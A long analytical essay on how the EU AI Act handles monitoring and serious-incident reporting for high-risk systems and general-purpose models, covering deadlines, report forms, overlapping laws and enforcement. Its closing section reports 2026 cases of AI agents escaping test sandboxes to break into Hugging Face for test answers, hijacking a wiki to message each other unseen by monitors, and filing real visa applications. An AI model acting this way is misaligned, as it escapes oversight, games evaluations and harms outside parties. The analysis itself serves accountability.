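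In March the share of applicants below the cut-off rises from 20% to 26% at one bank. That bank submits 10,000 applications a month, so the rise amounts to about 600 extra people, far too many to be chance. The share doesn't change at the other nine banks. The bank also passes on complaints from refused customers. When the firm examines the log entries, it finds that nearly all the extra refusals have a blank where part-time earnings should be. The bank had redesigned its application form, and the tool treats a blank as zero income.

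Under the draft standard, the firm must control the problem, determine how far it extends, find the cause, and check whether similar faults exist elsewhere. It tells the bank to stop relying on the scores, changes how the tool handles blanks, rescores the affected applicants, and checks the other nine banks' forms. It must then review whether the fix worked, here by checking whether the share returns to about 20%, and keep records of what it did.

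Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. If the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the provider must also inform the authority. That could well apply here, because most part-time workers are women and the fault may therefore amount to sex discrimination. For the same reason, the firm also has to consider whether this is a serious incident.

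The alert worked because the fault appeared suddenly and at a single bank. If the share had increased by half a point a month at all ten banks, it would have risen by 6 points in a year without crossing the firm's monthly limit.

Article 26 treats a financial institution's monitoring duty as fulfilled if it follows the internal-governance rules in EU financial law. It's unclear whether this exception also covers the duty to inform the provider, which is in the same subparagraph. If it does, the bank could lawfully have chosen not to tell the provider about the complaints.

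### From a binding template to a voluntary one

The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of the elements to include, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power after the deadline had passed. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers would be freer to tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

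This is a reasonable argument if the aim is to find faults, since a triage tool and an exam scorer share few useful warning signs. But monitoring different signs makes comparison harder. Suppose two firms sell CV-sorting tools. One tracks the monthly gap in pass rates between men and women, and the other counts complaints per 1,000 applicants. Both might comply with Article 72, yet nobody could tell from their data which tool was fairer. Sidhu and colleagues describe the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap in how the world handles AI incidents.

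It is unclear how much the Omnibus reduced comparability. A binding template for the plan might have standardised only the headings and let each provider choose its own measures. The voluntary template could also become the norm if authorities and large customers come to expect it.

Technical standards could also bring some uniformity, but the first one probably won't bring much. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management, as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The October 2025 draft, which may differ from the final text, requires providers to track how well their risk controls work, using qualitative or quantitative indicators. Providers also define for themselves what counts as a breach of their quality objectives, which might be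 a single event, a cluster of events over a set period, a shift in performance over time, or a result outside a tolerance range. The draft gives no numbers for any of these, and could hardly do so because it covers every sector.

Some providers do not need a separate plan. Providers of products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, may add the AI Act's elements to their existing monitoring plan, as long as the protection is equivalent. Medical device makers already have to report certain upward trends in minor incidents. Financial institutions that provide credit-scoring systems have the same option. A bank that builds its own scoring tool can therefore monitor it within its existing risk procedures, while a software firm that sells an identical tool needs a separate plan. The paragraph that allows this still calls for merging plans "using the template", although the template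 is now supposed to be voluntary.

### What monitoring misses

A provider mostly sees what its software receives and returns. If a wrong credit score stops a family from buying a home, the logs won't show it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud companies, downstream developers and other partners, none of which has all of them. When many people are each affected slightly, providers and deployers may learn of it only if those people report it.

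Logs can also miss failures in how people and AI systems work together. The conference paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough for high-risk uses, because many consequential failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises. For example, an ordinary log would show that a tool marked a scan as clear and that a doctor agreed, but it might not show that the doctor never opened the image.

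Even with complete logs, a provider can count errors only if it knows the right answers, which engineers call the ground truth. With a credit scorer, a borrower may take a year or more to default, and by then a log kept for the six-month minimum would be gone. (The Act arguably requires these logs to be kept longer, because the retention period must suit the system's purpose and six months hardly does.) If an applicant is refused a loan, the provider never learns whether they would have repaid it, so a tool that wrongly turned away thousands of good borrowers could still have an excellent record on the loans that went ahead. Banks could find out more by lending to a small random sample of the applicants that the tool would refuse, but they would lose money on some of those loans.

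To test for ethnic bias, a provider also needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as specially protected data. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus gave deployers the same permission. Neither providers nor deployers have to ask applicants for their ethnicity, and applicants may not want to give it.

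Automated alerts also have gaps. Yan and colleagues (2025), in a study cited by Sidhu and colleagues, analysed production incidents in generative-AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. This figure doesn't measure how many incidents monitors miss overall, because the data would not include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed, and monitors might have detected some of the human-reported incidents soon afterwards. But software can detect an outage or a slow response in a cloud service fairly easily. A biased ranking of job applicants is much harder to detect automatically, so monitors for high-risk systems will probably miss a larger share of incidents.

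Providers can make their monitors more sensitive, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that this gives people more alerts to check. Suppose a tool produces a million scores a month, of which 50 are seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the sound scores would raise 45 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Staff who find a real problem in fewer than one alert in a hundred may well stop looking carefully.

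### When is an updated system still the same system?

Providers collect monitoring data over years, while the software being monitored may change every few weeks. The Act deals with this through the concept of substantial modification, which also matters for the exemption of older systems. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. After any other update, the system is legally the same one as before.

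Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. CERRE notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor with a broad plan for future changes might retrain a CV-sorting tool every year for a decade without it counting as a new system, provided the risks stay within the limits originally assessed.

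CERRE considers it unclear whether several kinds of change count as substantial modifications. Besides routine retraining, one example is a retailer that starts using a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs to fill all its vacancies. Another is lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews but leaves the code and training data the same. Even replacing the underlying general-purpose model might not count if the initial assessment anticipated it. CERRE asks for guidance with worked examples, like the existing guidance for medical software. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on the subject.

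Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, draws on the philosophy of artefacts to propose a test for whether a system remains the same. It must keep its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and the level at which it meets them. In his example, a vendor retrains a hospital triage tool overnight for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The vendor also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the vendor insists that the tool is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's test, the clinicians are right unless the vendor's documentation had provided for the changes.

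Applied strictly, this test would also count a system as new whenever it became more accurate. That seems impractical as a trigger for a new conformity assessment, since vendors would have a reason to avoid improvements. But it is closer to what a statistician needs, because an old version's errors are weak evidence about a new version with a different error rate.

However, treating every version separately can leave too few cases to measure a rare fault. Suppose a tool makes 120,000 decisions a year and has a fault that appears about once in 20,000 decisions. An analyst who pools the whole year would expect six cases. If the vendor updates the tool every month and the analyst separates the versions, the expected number falls to half a case per version, and most versions will show none. The analyst can safely pool the versions only if the updates left the fault rate unchanged, which is often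 what the analyst is trying to find out.

Ferrario finds that the Act also has no test for whether two standalone high-risk systems in use at the same time, such as a hiring tool and a rebranded copy of it, count as the same system. If one of them discriminates, the authority has to decide whether the other needs the same correction, and anyone calculating an incident rate has to decide whether to combine their records. Reliable version numbers would help with both decisions. The draft quality-management standard suggests documenting how to tell versions apart, but only as an option for changes the provider planned in advance. Article 12 does not expressly require logs to record which version produced a result.

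## How is a serious incident reported, and who sees the report?

A provider can usually keep its monitoring data to itself, but Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities. This duty very likely won't apply to anyone before December 2027. Under the Act, the Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the duty, and it published a draft about eight weeks late.

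### The deadlines

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where it occurred, as can happen with online software, the European Commission would have the provider report to the authority in the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

The legal text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page reproduces, requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still looking for the cause. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was responsible. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical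 infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. One version of the definition requires harm to people in at least two states other than the one where the breach began or the company is based. The other requires the same operator to commit the same kind of breach in at least three states at once. The Commission says the event must also qualify as a serious incident.

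This could matter a good deal for biased software. The Commission's examples of shared interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. Discrimination isn't among them, but the Commission's general description, an interest that a group of people share, seems to cover women whom a hiring tool rejects. If so, a vendor has two days to report a biased tool that it sells in four countries, but 15 days if it sells the tool in only one. Software vendors often sell across borders, and the Commission wants reports only of large-scale infringements, so two days may become the usual deadline for rights cases, which leaves very little time to work out whether a gap in pass rates amounts to discrimination.

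Article 73 therefore allows an incomplete first report, with a complete one to follow. It sets no deadline for the complete report.

Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations as far as they can apply to a deployer. For example, a supermarket chain whose software vendor has gone bankrupt would have to report and investigate an incident involving software which it cannot inspect.

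### Investigation and response

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, which in the Commission's draft includes answering them within 24 hours.

The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. The Act covers alterations made during an investigation, but the Commission would extend the rule to any change that could hamper the authority's work. The Commission's examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

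The wider reading is in tension with the duty in Article 20 to correct a non-compliant system immediately. A vendor can probably satisfy both by sending the authority a short notice and saving a copy of the faulty version, with its logs, before installing the fix. This is harder for a tool that retrains every night, because the version that caused the harm may be gone before anyone notices a problem.

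Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority must take "appropriate measures" under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. These measures are for products that pose a serious risk and include recalls and sales bans. If the first report is incomplete, the authority may have to decide on measures before the provider has found the cause.

Suppose a vendor launches a CV-sorting tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started, and sells it only to employers in Italy.

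| Date in 2028 | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | An employer notices that almost no applicants with Arabic names have reached its shortlist since a February update | The employer must inform the vendor and the authority, within 24 hours in the Commission's draft |
| 7 March | The vendor reads the employer's message | The 15 days start, so the last possible date is 22 March |
| 10 March | The vendor finds the same pattern at 40 other employers and files an incomplete report | A causal link is now reasonably likely, so the vendor must report immediately |
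| 13 March | The vendor tells the authority that it will undo the update, saves a copy of the faulty version and then does so | The vendor must inform the authority before altering the system |
| 17 March | The authority restricts use of the tool until the vendor has shown that the fix works | Seven days after the report arrived |
| 14 April | The vendor files its final report, with the cause | No fixed deadline |

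If the vendor had customers in four countries and the two-day limit applied, its report would have been due on 9 March, before it had checked its logs. The report could have contained little more than one employer's complaint.

The vendor might argue that its 15 days started on 10 March, because on 7 March it knew only that one customer had a strange shortlist. A serious incident is by definition one that the system led to, and in the Commission's draft a rights infringement must also be large-scale. The authority would reply that the 15 days are meant to give the vendor time to establish the link, so they must start before it is established. The authority seems to have the better argument, but a company with a slow investigation has a reason to prefer the vendor's. The Act also counts from the deployer's awareness "where applicable", but doesn't specify when that is. Counting from the employer's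 discovery would make the deadline 21 March.

### What the form records

The draft guidance came with a form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). Much of it is for contact details. The rest covers the dates, the type of harm, the system, what happened, and the provider's analysis of the cause.

Several fields on the form would help a statistician. The form records separate dates for the incident, its detection, and the company's realisation that it had to report. With enough reports, an analyst could measure how long harms go unnoticed and how long companies deliberate. The software version would let an analyst separate reports about different versions, and the system's registration number in the EU database would let them group reports about the same product, though that database covers Annex III systems and not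 products such as lifts. Another field records whether the company has reported the incident under other laws, which would help to find duplicates.

A provider can also close a case as "non-reportable" and explain why. If authorities kept those files, they would have a small collection of borderline cases that could show how companies interpret the definition.

The most important figure missing from the form is the amount of use. It has no field for how many decisions the system made, how many hours it ran or how many customers have it. Suppose authorities receive 12 reports about a hiring tool that sorted 6 million applications and 3 about another that sorted 300,000. The second tool has a quarter as many reports but five times the incident rate, at 10 per million applications compared with 2. Providers could often supply the amount of use easily from their logs. Some of the form's wording,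 such as "manufacturer awareness date", seems to come from the EU form for medical-device incidents, which does have a field for the number of devices on the market.

Adding a field on the incident form for how much a system is used would solve only part of the problem, because providers file the form only when they report an incident. Authorities still wouldn't know the total use of hiring tools, and the tools missing from the data would be those with the best records or the least candid providers. To calculate an incident rate for the whole sector, authorities would need regular usage figures from every provider, including those with no incidents.

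The form's only measure of an incident's size is the "estimated number of users affected". For a hiring tool, the user in the ordinary sense is the employer, while the people harmed are the applicants. For the incident in the timeline, one vendor might enter 41 and another 3,000, and both could defend their answer. The form also lacks a severity scale and a field for the number of deaths. It has tick-boxes for the type of harm, but the description, effects and causes are free text. Someone would have to read and code every report to count how many incidents came from a faulty update, for example.

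Duplicate reports are another difficulty, because the form has space for only one authority and the provider must report in each state where the incident occurred. A fault that harms people in five countries could produce five initial reports, five follow-ups and five final reports. Each follow-up can carry the reference number assigned by its national authority, but no common number links the five files. An analyst would have to match them by product, version and date.

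### How other reporting laws split the record

Under Article 73(9), Annex III providers that already have equivalent reporting duties must report only infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices. These limits are meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice, which the law firm A&O Shearman called "reporting fatigue" in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

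The European Commission relies on three other laws to apply paragraph 9. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, operators of essential services such as power and water have 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt the service or could do so. NIS2, the main EU law on cybersecurity, requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. DORA, a regulation on IT risks in finance, requires reports of major IT incidents on a standard template.

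| AI system | Where rights infringements go | Where other serious harms go |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and exam tools | Article 73 | Article 73 |
| Control of power, water or traffic | Article 73 | Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2 |
| A bank's credit scoring | Article 73 | DORA |
| Medical devices | Article 73, to an authority that the state chooses | Medical-device law |
| Lifts and toys | Article 73 | Article 73, and possibly product law as well |
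| Cars, trains and aircraft | Sector law, if anywhere | Sector law |

This is the Commission's reading, and it is probably too broad for infrastructure. Paragraph 9 applies to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent duties. The other laws mostly put the duty on the operator, such as the electricity company, which often did not make the AI. A software firm that sells a grid-control system may have no duty under NIS2. Read literally, Article 73 would then apply to that firm in full, and the firm would have to report a permanently disabled substation.

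Other parts of the law and the draft support the literal reading. Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption, which would almost never apply if providers of infrastructure systems did not have to report it. Under the draft, providers should also treat certain disruptions that customers have reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act, which would be nearly pointless if providers never had to report them. The same argument applies to a software firm that sells credit scoring to banks, since DORA's reporting duty falls on the banks.

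Whichever reading prevails, incidents involving one product can be reported to several authorities. Suppose a bank's own credit-scoring system goes down for two days, is then found to penalise applicants from certain postcodes, and later leaks their data. The bank reports the outage to the financial supervisor under DORA, the discrimination to the AI Act authority, and the leak to the data-protection authority under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. If attackers exploit a flaw in a software product, its maker may also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

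Those laws have different thresholds and count different things. A power company's notice about a blackout may not mention that an AI system was involved. If a fault in a hospital triage tool delays treatment mainly for one ethnic group, it could produce an injury report in the medical-device system and a discrimination report under Article 73. An analyst who had only the Article 73 report would see the discrimination but not the injuries. The Commission has promised to specify how the reporting duties interact.

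### Who receives the report

The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not the authority has taken action. If a report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities.

All 27 member states have named their rights bodies, according to a June 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. The number per country ranges from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Under the Omnibus, these bodies can obtain documents they need for their work from the market surveillance authority in machine-readable form. The authority must ask the provider for any documents it doesn't hold. An equality body could use this power to compare all the reports about hiring tools in its country.

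Under Article 75(1a), reports about systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own model or those inside the largest platforms, go directly to the Office instead of a national authority. The deadlines are the same. For example, a model company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model reports incidents to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a nearly identical tool on the same model reports them to the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

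The AI Office must then promptly send the relevant information to one national authority, in the state where the provider or its representative is based. The harm may have occurred in another state. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the AI Office might have to tell the Irish authority about an incident in Poland but could choose whether to tell the Polish authority. Rights bodies should still be notified, because that part of Article 73 applies to the AI Office too.

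The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for AI that the EU's own institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page.

### How many authorities are ready?

A Future of Life Institute survey in June, ten months after the deadline, found that nine member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities. The remaining six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had counted eight national contact points on the Commission's list.

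*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a very different number. That total presumably includes existing inspectorates for toys, lifts and other products, which become responsible for AI in those products. So the EU has plenty of inspectors, but in many countries nobody is clearly responsible for the Annex III uses, for which the first Article 73 reports are due.

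Even a formal designation may not settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute listed Denmark as one of the nine, based on a law in force since August 2025. Yet *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. on 6 August 2026, stated that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The two sources may be describing different tasks under the Act.

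National systems will also differ a lot. Cyprus has one authority for everything, Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies, and the Netherlands plans to use ten. If each body decides for itself what "large scale" means, Irish reports may differ from one another almost as much as from Cypriot ones. The Commission can take states to court for failing to designate an authority, but that won't ensure the authority has trained staff.

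The AI Office is also short of staff. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's powers over general-purpose models were about to start. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget process.

### What the public can see

Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports, summaries of them, or even the number of reports. Article 78 requires the authorities and the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as security interests and ongoing investigations. Journalists and researchers who ask for individual reports can expect refusals or heavy redactions.

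The confidentiality rules in Article 78 are a much weaker reason to withhold totals than to withhold individual reports. A table showing 14 reports about hiring tools and 6 about credit scoring in 2029 would not reveal any source code. It could identify a company in a small market, such as border-control software with only two or three vendors, but statistical offices routinely handle that problem by merging small categories. The authorities could therefore publish totals without a change in the law.

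The Act does not require a pooled incident database, though the Commission would be the natural place for one because national authorities and the AI Office should notify it of every incident. The Act's public EU database lists Annex III systems, not incidents. The draft guidance has only one unfinished line on the Commission's role, which mentions informing other authorities and an "Alert System", probably the EU's rapid-alert network for dangerous products. That network's public website, Safety Gate, carries warnings about individual products such as unsafe toys. Similar warnings about AI would be useful to buyers but would not provide statistics.

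The public will learn of some incidents through enforcement, because the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance by the systems it supervises, naming the parties and any penalties. These incidents will be a small and unusual sample, since most presumably won't lead to a formal decision. The AI Office also shares some information with selected outsiders. On 16 November 2026, it gave the Act's Advisory Forum, a group from industry and civil society, an overview of technological developments that included incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

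California does require a summary under SB 53. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports stay exempt from the state's public-records law, and the summary must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A regulator can thus publish totals while keeping individual reports confidential. California's totals will probably be very small because the law defines such incidents narrowly, and developers don't have to report how much their systems are used either. The EU has more to gain from publishing a summary because it will have far more systems in scope.

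### Does it pay to report?

A company that discovers a serious incident has to weigh the risk of a fine for not reporting it against the trouble a report may bring. The Act generally caps fines for breaches by providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two.

This ceiling may not apply to a missing report, because Article 99(4), which sets it, lists the articles it covers and Article 73 is not among them. National laws must provide penalties for every infringement, so a provider that fails to report can still face a fine, but the amount may vary by country. An authority could also argue that the provider lacked proper reporting procedures, which are part of the quality-management duties that Article 99(4) does cover. The list includes the deployer's duty to pass on serious incidents, so in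 some countries a deployer might face a higher maximum fine than a provider for failing to report. For systems under the AI Office, however, the Office can fine a provider under the general ceiling for breaking any applicable provision, up to five years after the infringement.

After a company reports an incident, the authority may also restrict or recall the product, and an equality body that learns of the incident may help victims sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence about injuries and property damage, but victims of discrimination have to rely on other laws.

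The Commission's form ends with a disclaimer that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes a similar assurance for general-purpose models. The form's disclaimer should stop a claimant from presenting it as a confession, but a final report that names a faulty update as the root cause would still be very useful to a claimant who obtained it. Article 73 gives the provider no immunity for reporting. The main benefit of being open comes from the rules on fines, which require authorities to consider whether the company itself told them about the infringement.

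A rough calculation shows how a vendor that cared only about money could be better off not reporting an incident. Suppose a small vendor has €20 million in turnover and its tool has wrongly rejected many applicants. If the general ceiling applies, the maximum fine for not reporting is 3% of turnover, or €600,000, so with a 10% chance of discovery the expected cost of not reporting is at most €60,000. Suppose also that 1,000 applicants could each win €2,000 in court, or €2 million in total, and that a report makes this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of reporting is then €200,000, before the cost of any recall.

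If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the expected fine reaches €300,000 and reporting becomes the cheaper option. The deployer's separate duty matters a lot because a provider whose customer has already told the authority gains almost nothing by staying silent. Providers therefore have much more reason to report incidents that their customers can see, such as a sudden change in a shortlist, than a modest bias that shows up only when the provider pools data from hundreds of employers.

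## How do the duties work for general-purpose AI models?

Providers of the largest general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, so the only real cases so far come from them. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a mandate, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

Article 55(1)(c) sets out the duty in one sentence, and it covers only providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted by act legal. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

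The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, and it doesn't require model providers to have a monitoring plan like the one in Article 72. The duty to keep track of incidents implies some monitoring, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Providers can instead show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), in which case the Act's wording applies without fixed deadlines.

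The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. As under Article 73, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate category | 5 days |
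| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |
| Updates | No fixed interval | At least every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Final report | No deadline | Within 60 days of resolution |

Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that its agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) have broken into a company's servers. The initial report is due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If the provider resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

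Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents of a serious-incident report, including the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. The root-cause analysis can follow the initial report. The provider must also share related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. This is more than Article 73 requires, but the near-miss data reach the AI Office only after a serious incident has occurred. As with the form for high-risk systems, the provider doesn't have to report how much people were using the model.

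Signatories must look for incidents beyond their own records, for instance in media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users and the companies that build on their models a clear way to report problems. This matters because the model's provider is usually even further from the harm than the company that built the product.

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after release, which is meant to show whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable and whether the provider needs to update the safety report it has given the AI Office. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders to find flaws, watching public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider that sells its own products built on the model must monitor the model in those products. Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to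 the model, with some exceptions.

Like Article 72, the measure lets each provider choose what to track, so two companies' results may not be comparable. It also deals with monitoring after release, whereas the best-known incidents of 2026 began inside the companies.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving these models, with guidance on what it expects the reports to contain. The template is separate from the draft form for high-risk systems. Freshfields noted that the Commission's draft guidance on the meaning of "serious incident" covers only Article 73. A model provider can use the tests in that draft guidance, such as the "large scale" requirement for rights infringements, but has no official assurance that they apply to models.

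### A definition written for AI systems

Article 55 does not define "serious incident", so the general definition in Article 3(49) applies. That definition, as DLA Piper quotes it, begins with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". But Article 55 places the duty on the provider of a model, which the Act treats as only a component of a system.

This usually causes little trouble, because a model in use is always part of a system. The European Commission considers that the Act's definitions of systems and models together cover AI agents, so the rules for both apply. When an agent breaks into a server, a system has therefore malfunctioned, and the provider of the underlying model has to report it.

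The definition fits less well when an incident doesn't involve an AI system. If thieves copy a model's weights, no system has malfunctioned, and the theft may not yet have caused any of the four listed harms. The Code lists such a theft as a cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. A signatory could argue that this deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms, since the Code can't add to the Act. But breaches that cause those harms mostly fall under other deadlines already, so this reading would make the category nearly redundant. The drafters more likely meant that a serious breach must be reported even if it causes none of the harms. It is much less clear whether the Act requires this of companies that haven't signed the Code.

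Because the duties for AI systems and models overlap, adding up the reports made under each could count the same incident twice. From December 2027, if a start-up's hiring tool discriminates because of a flaw in the model it runs on, the start-up may have to report under Article 73 and the model's provider under Article 55.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Hugging Face had told the police but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

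OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. California officials said that it did not meet the threshold of their state's law (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*). The EU duty can therefore bring in a report where California's does not, although OpenAI might have filed out of caution rather than because it accepted that it had to.

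In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months, the agents had written about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways nobody intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen, that nobody has shown measurable harm, and that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents.

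Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web took him to mean a report about the wiki. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) adds that the Commission did not disclose when OpenAI submitted the report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one.

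The Belga news agency's version, published in The Brussels Times as *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), mentions the report without linking it to either incident. Regnier may have been asked about the wiki and answered about the earlier report on Hugging Face, which would reconcile the accounts. Euractiv's article is also later and explicitly separates the two incidents, so its version seems somewhat more likely.

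The incident at RubyGems, an online software registry, is the one for which the Commission confirmed that it had no formal report. Independent researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and, in their account, had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The incident was at least a near miss if the researchers are right, but there was probably nothing to report if OpenAI's account is correct. Euractiv inferred from the three cases that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

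Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes further unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form found the real form online when the practice copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the US government what had happened.

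The visa applications would be hard to report as a serious incident in the EU, since they caused no apparent harm and affected an American agency. But they are evidence of the same kind of failure as the other incidents, in which a model that met an obstacle in a test carried on in the real world. In the US, the White House's AI task force responded by saying developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then asked a defence official to design a process for doing so.

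### Does the duty cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its aim is to support innovation and scientific freedom, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as a test of how far the law reaches. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped during development. He thought the legislators never foresaw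 such escapes.

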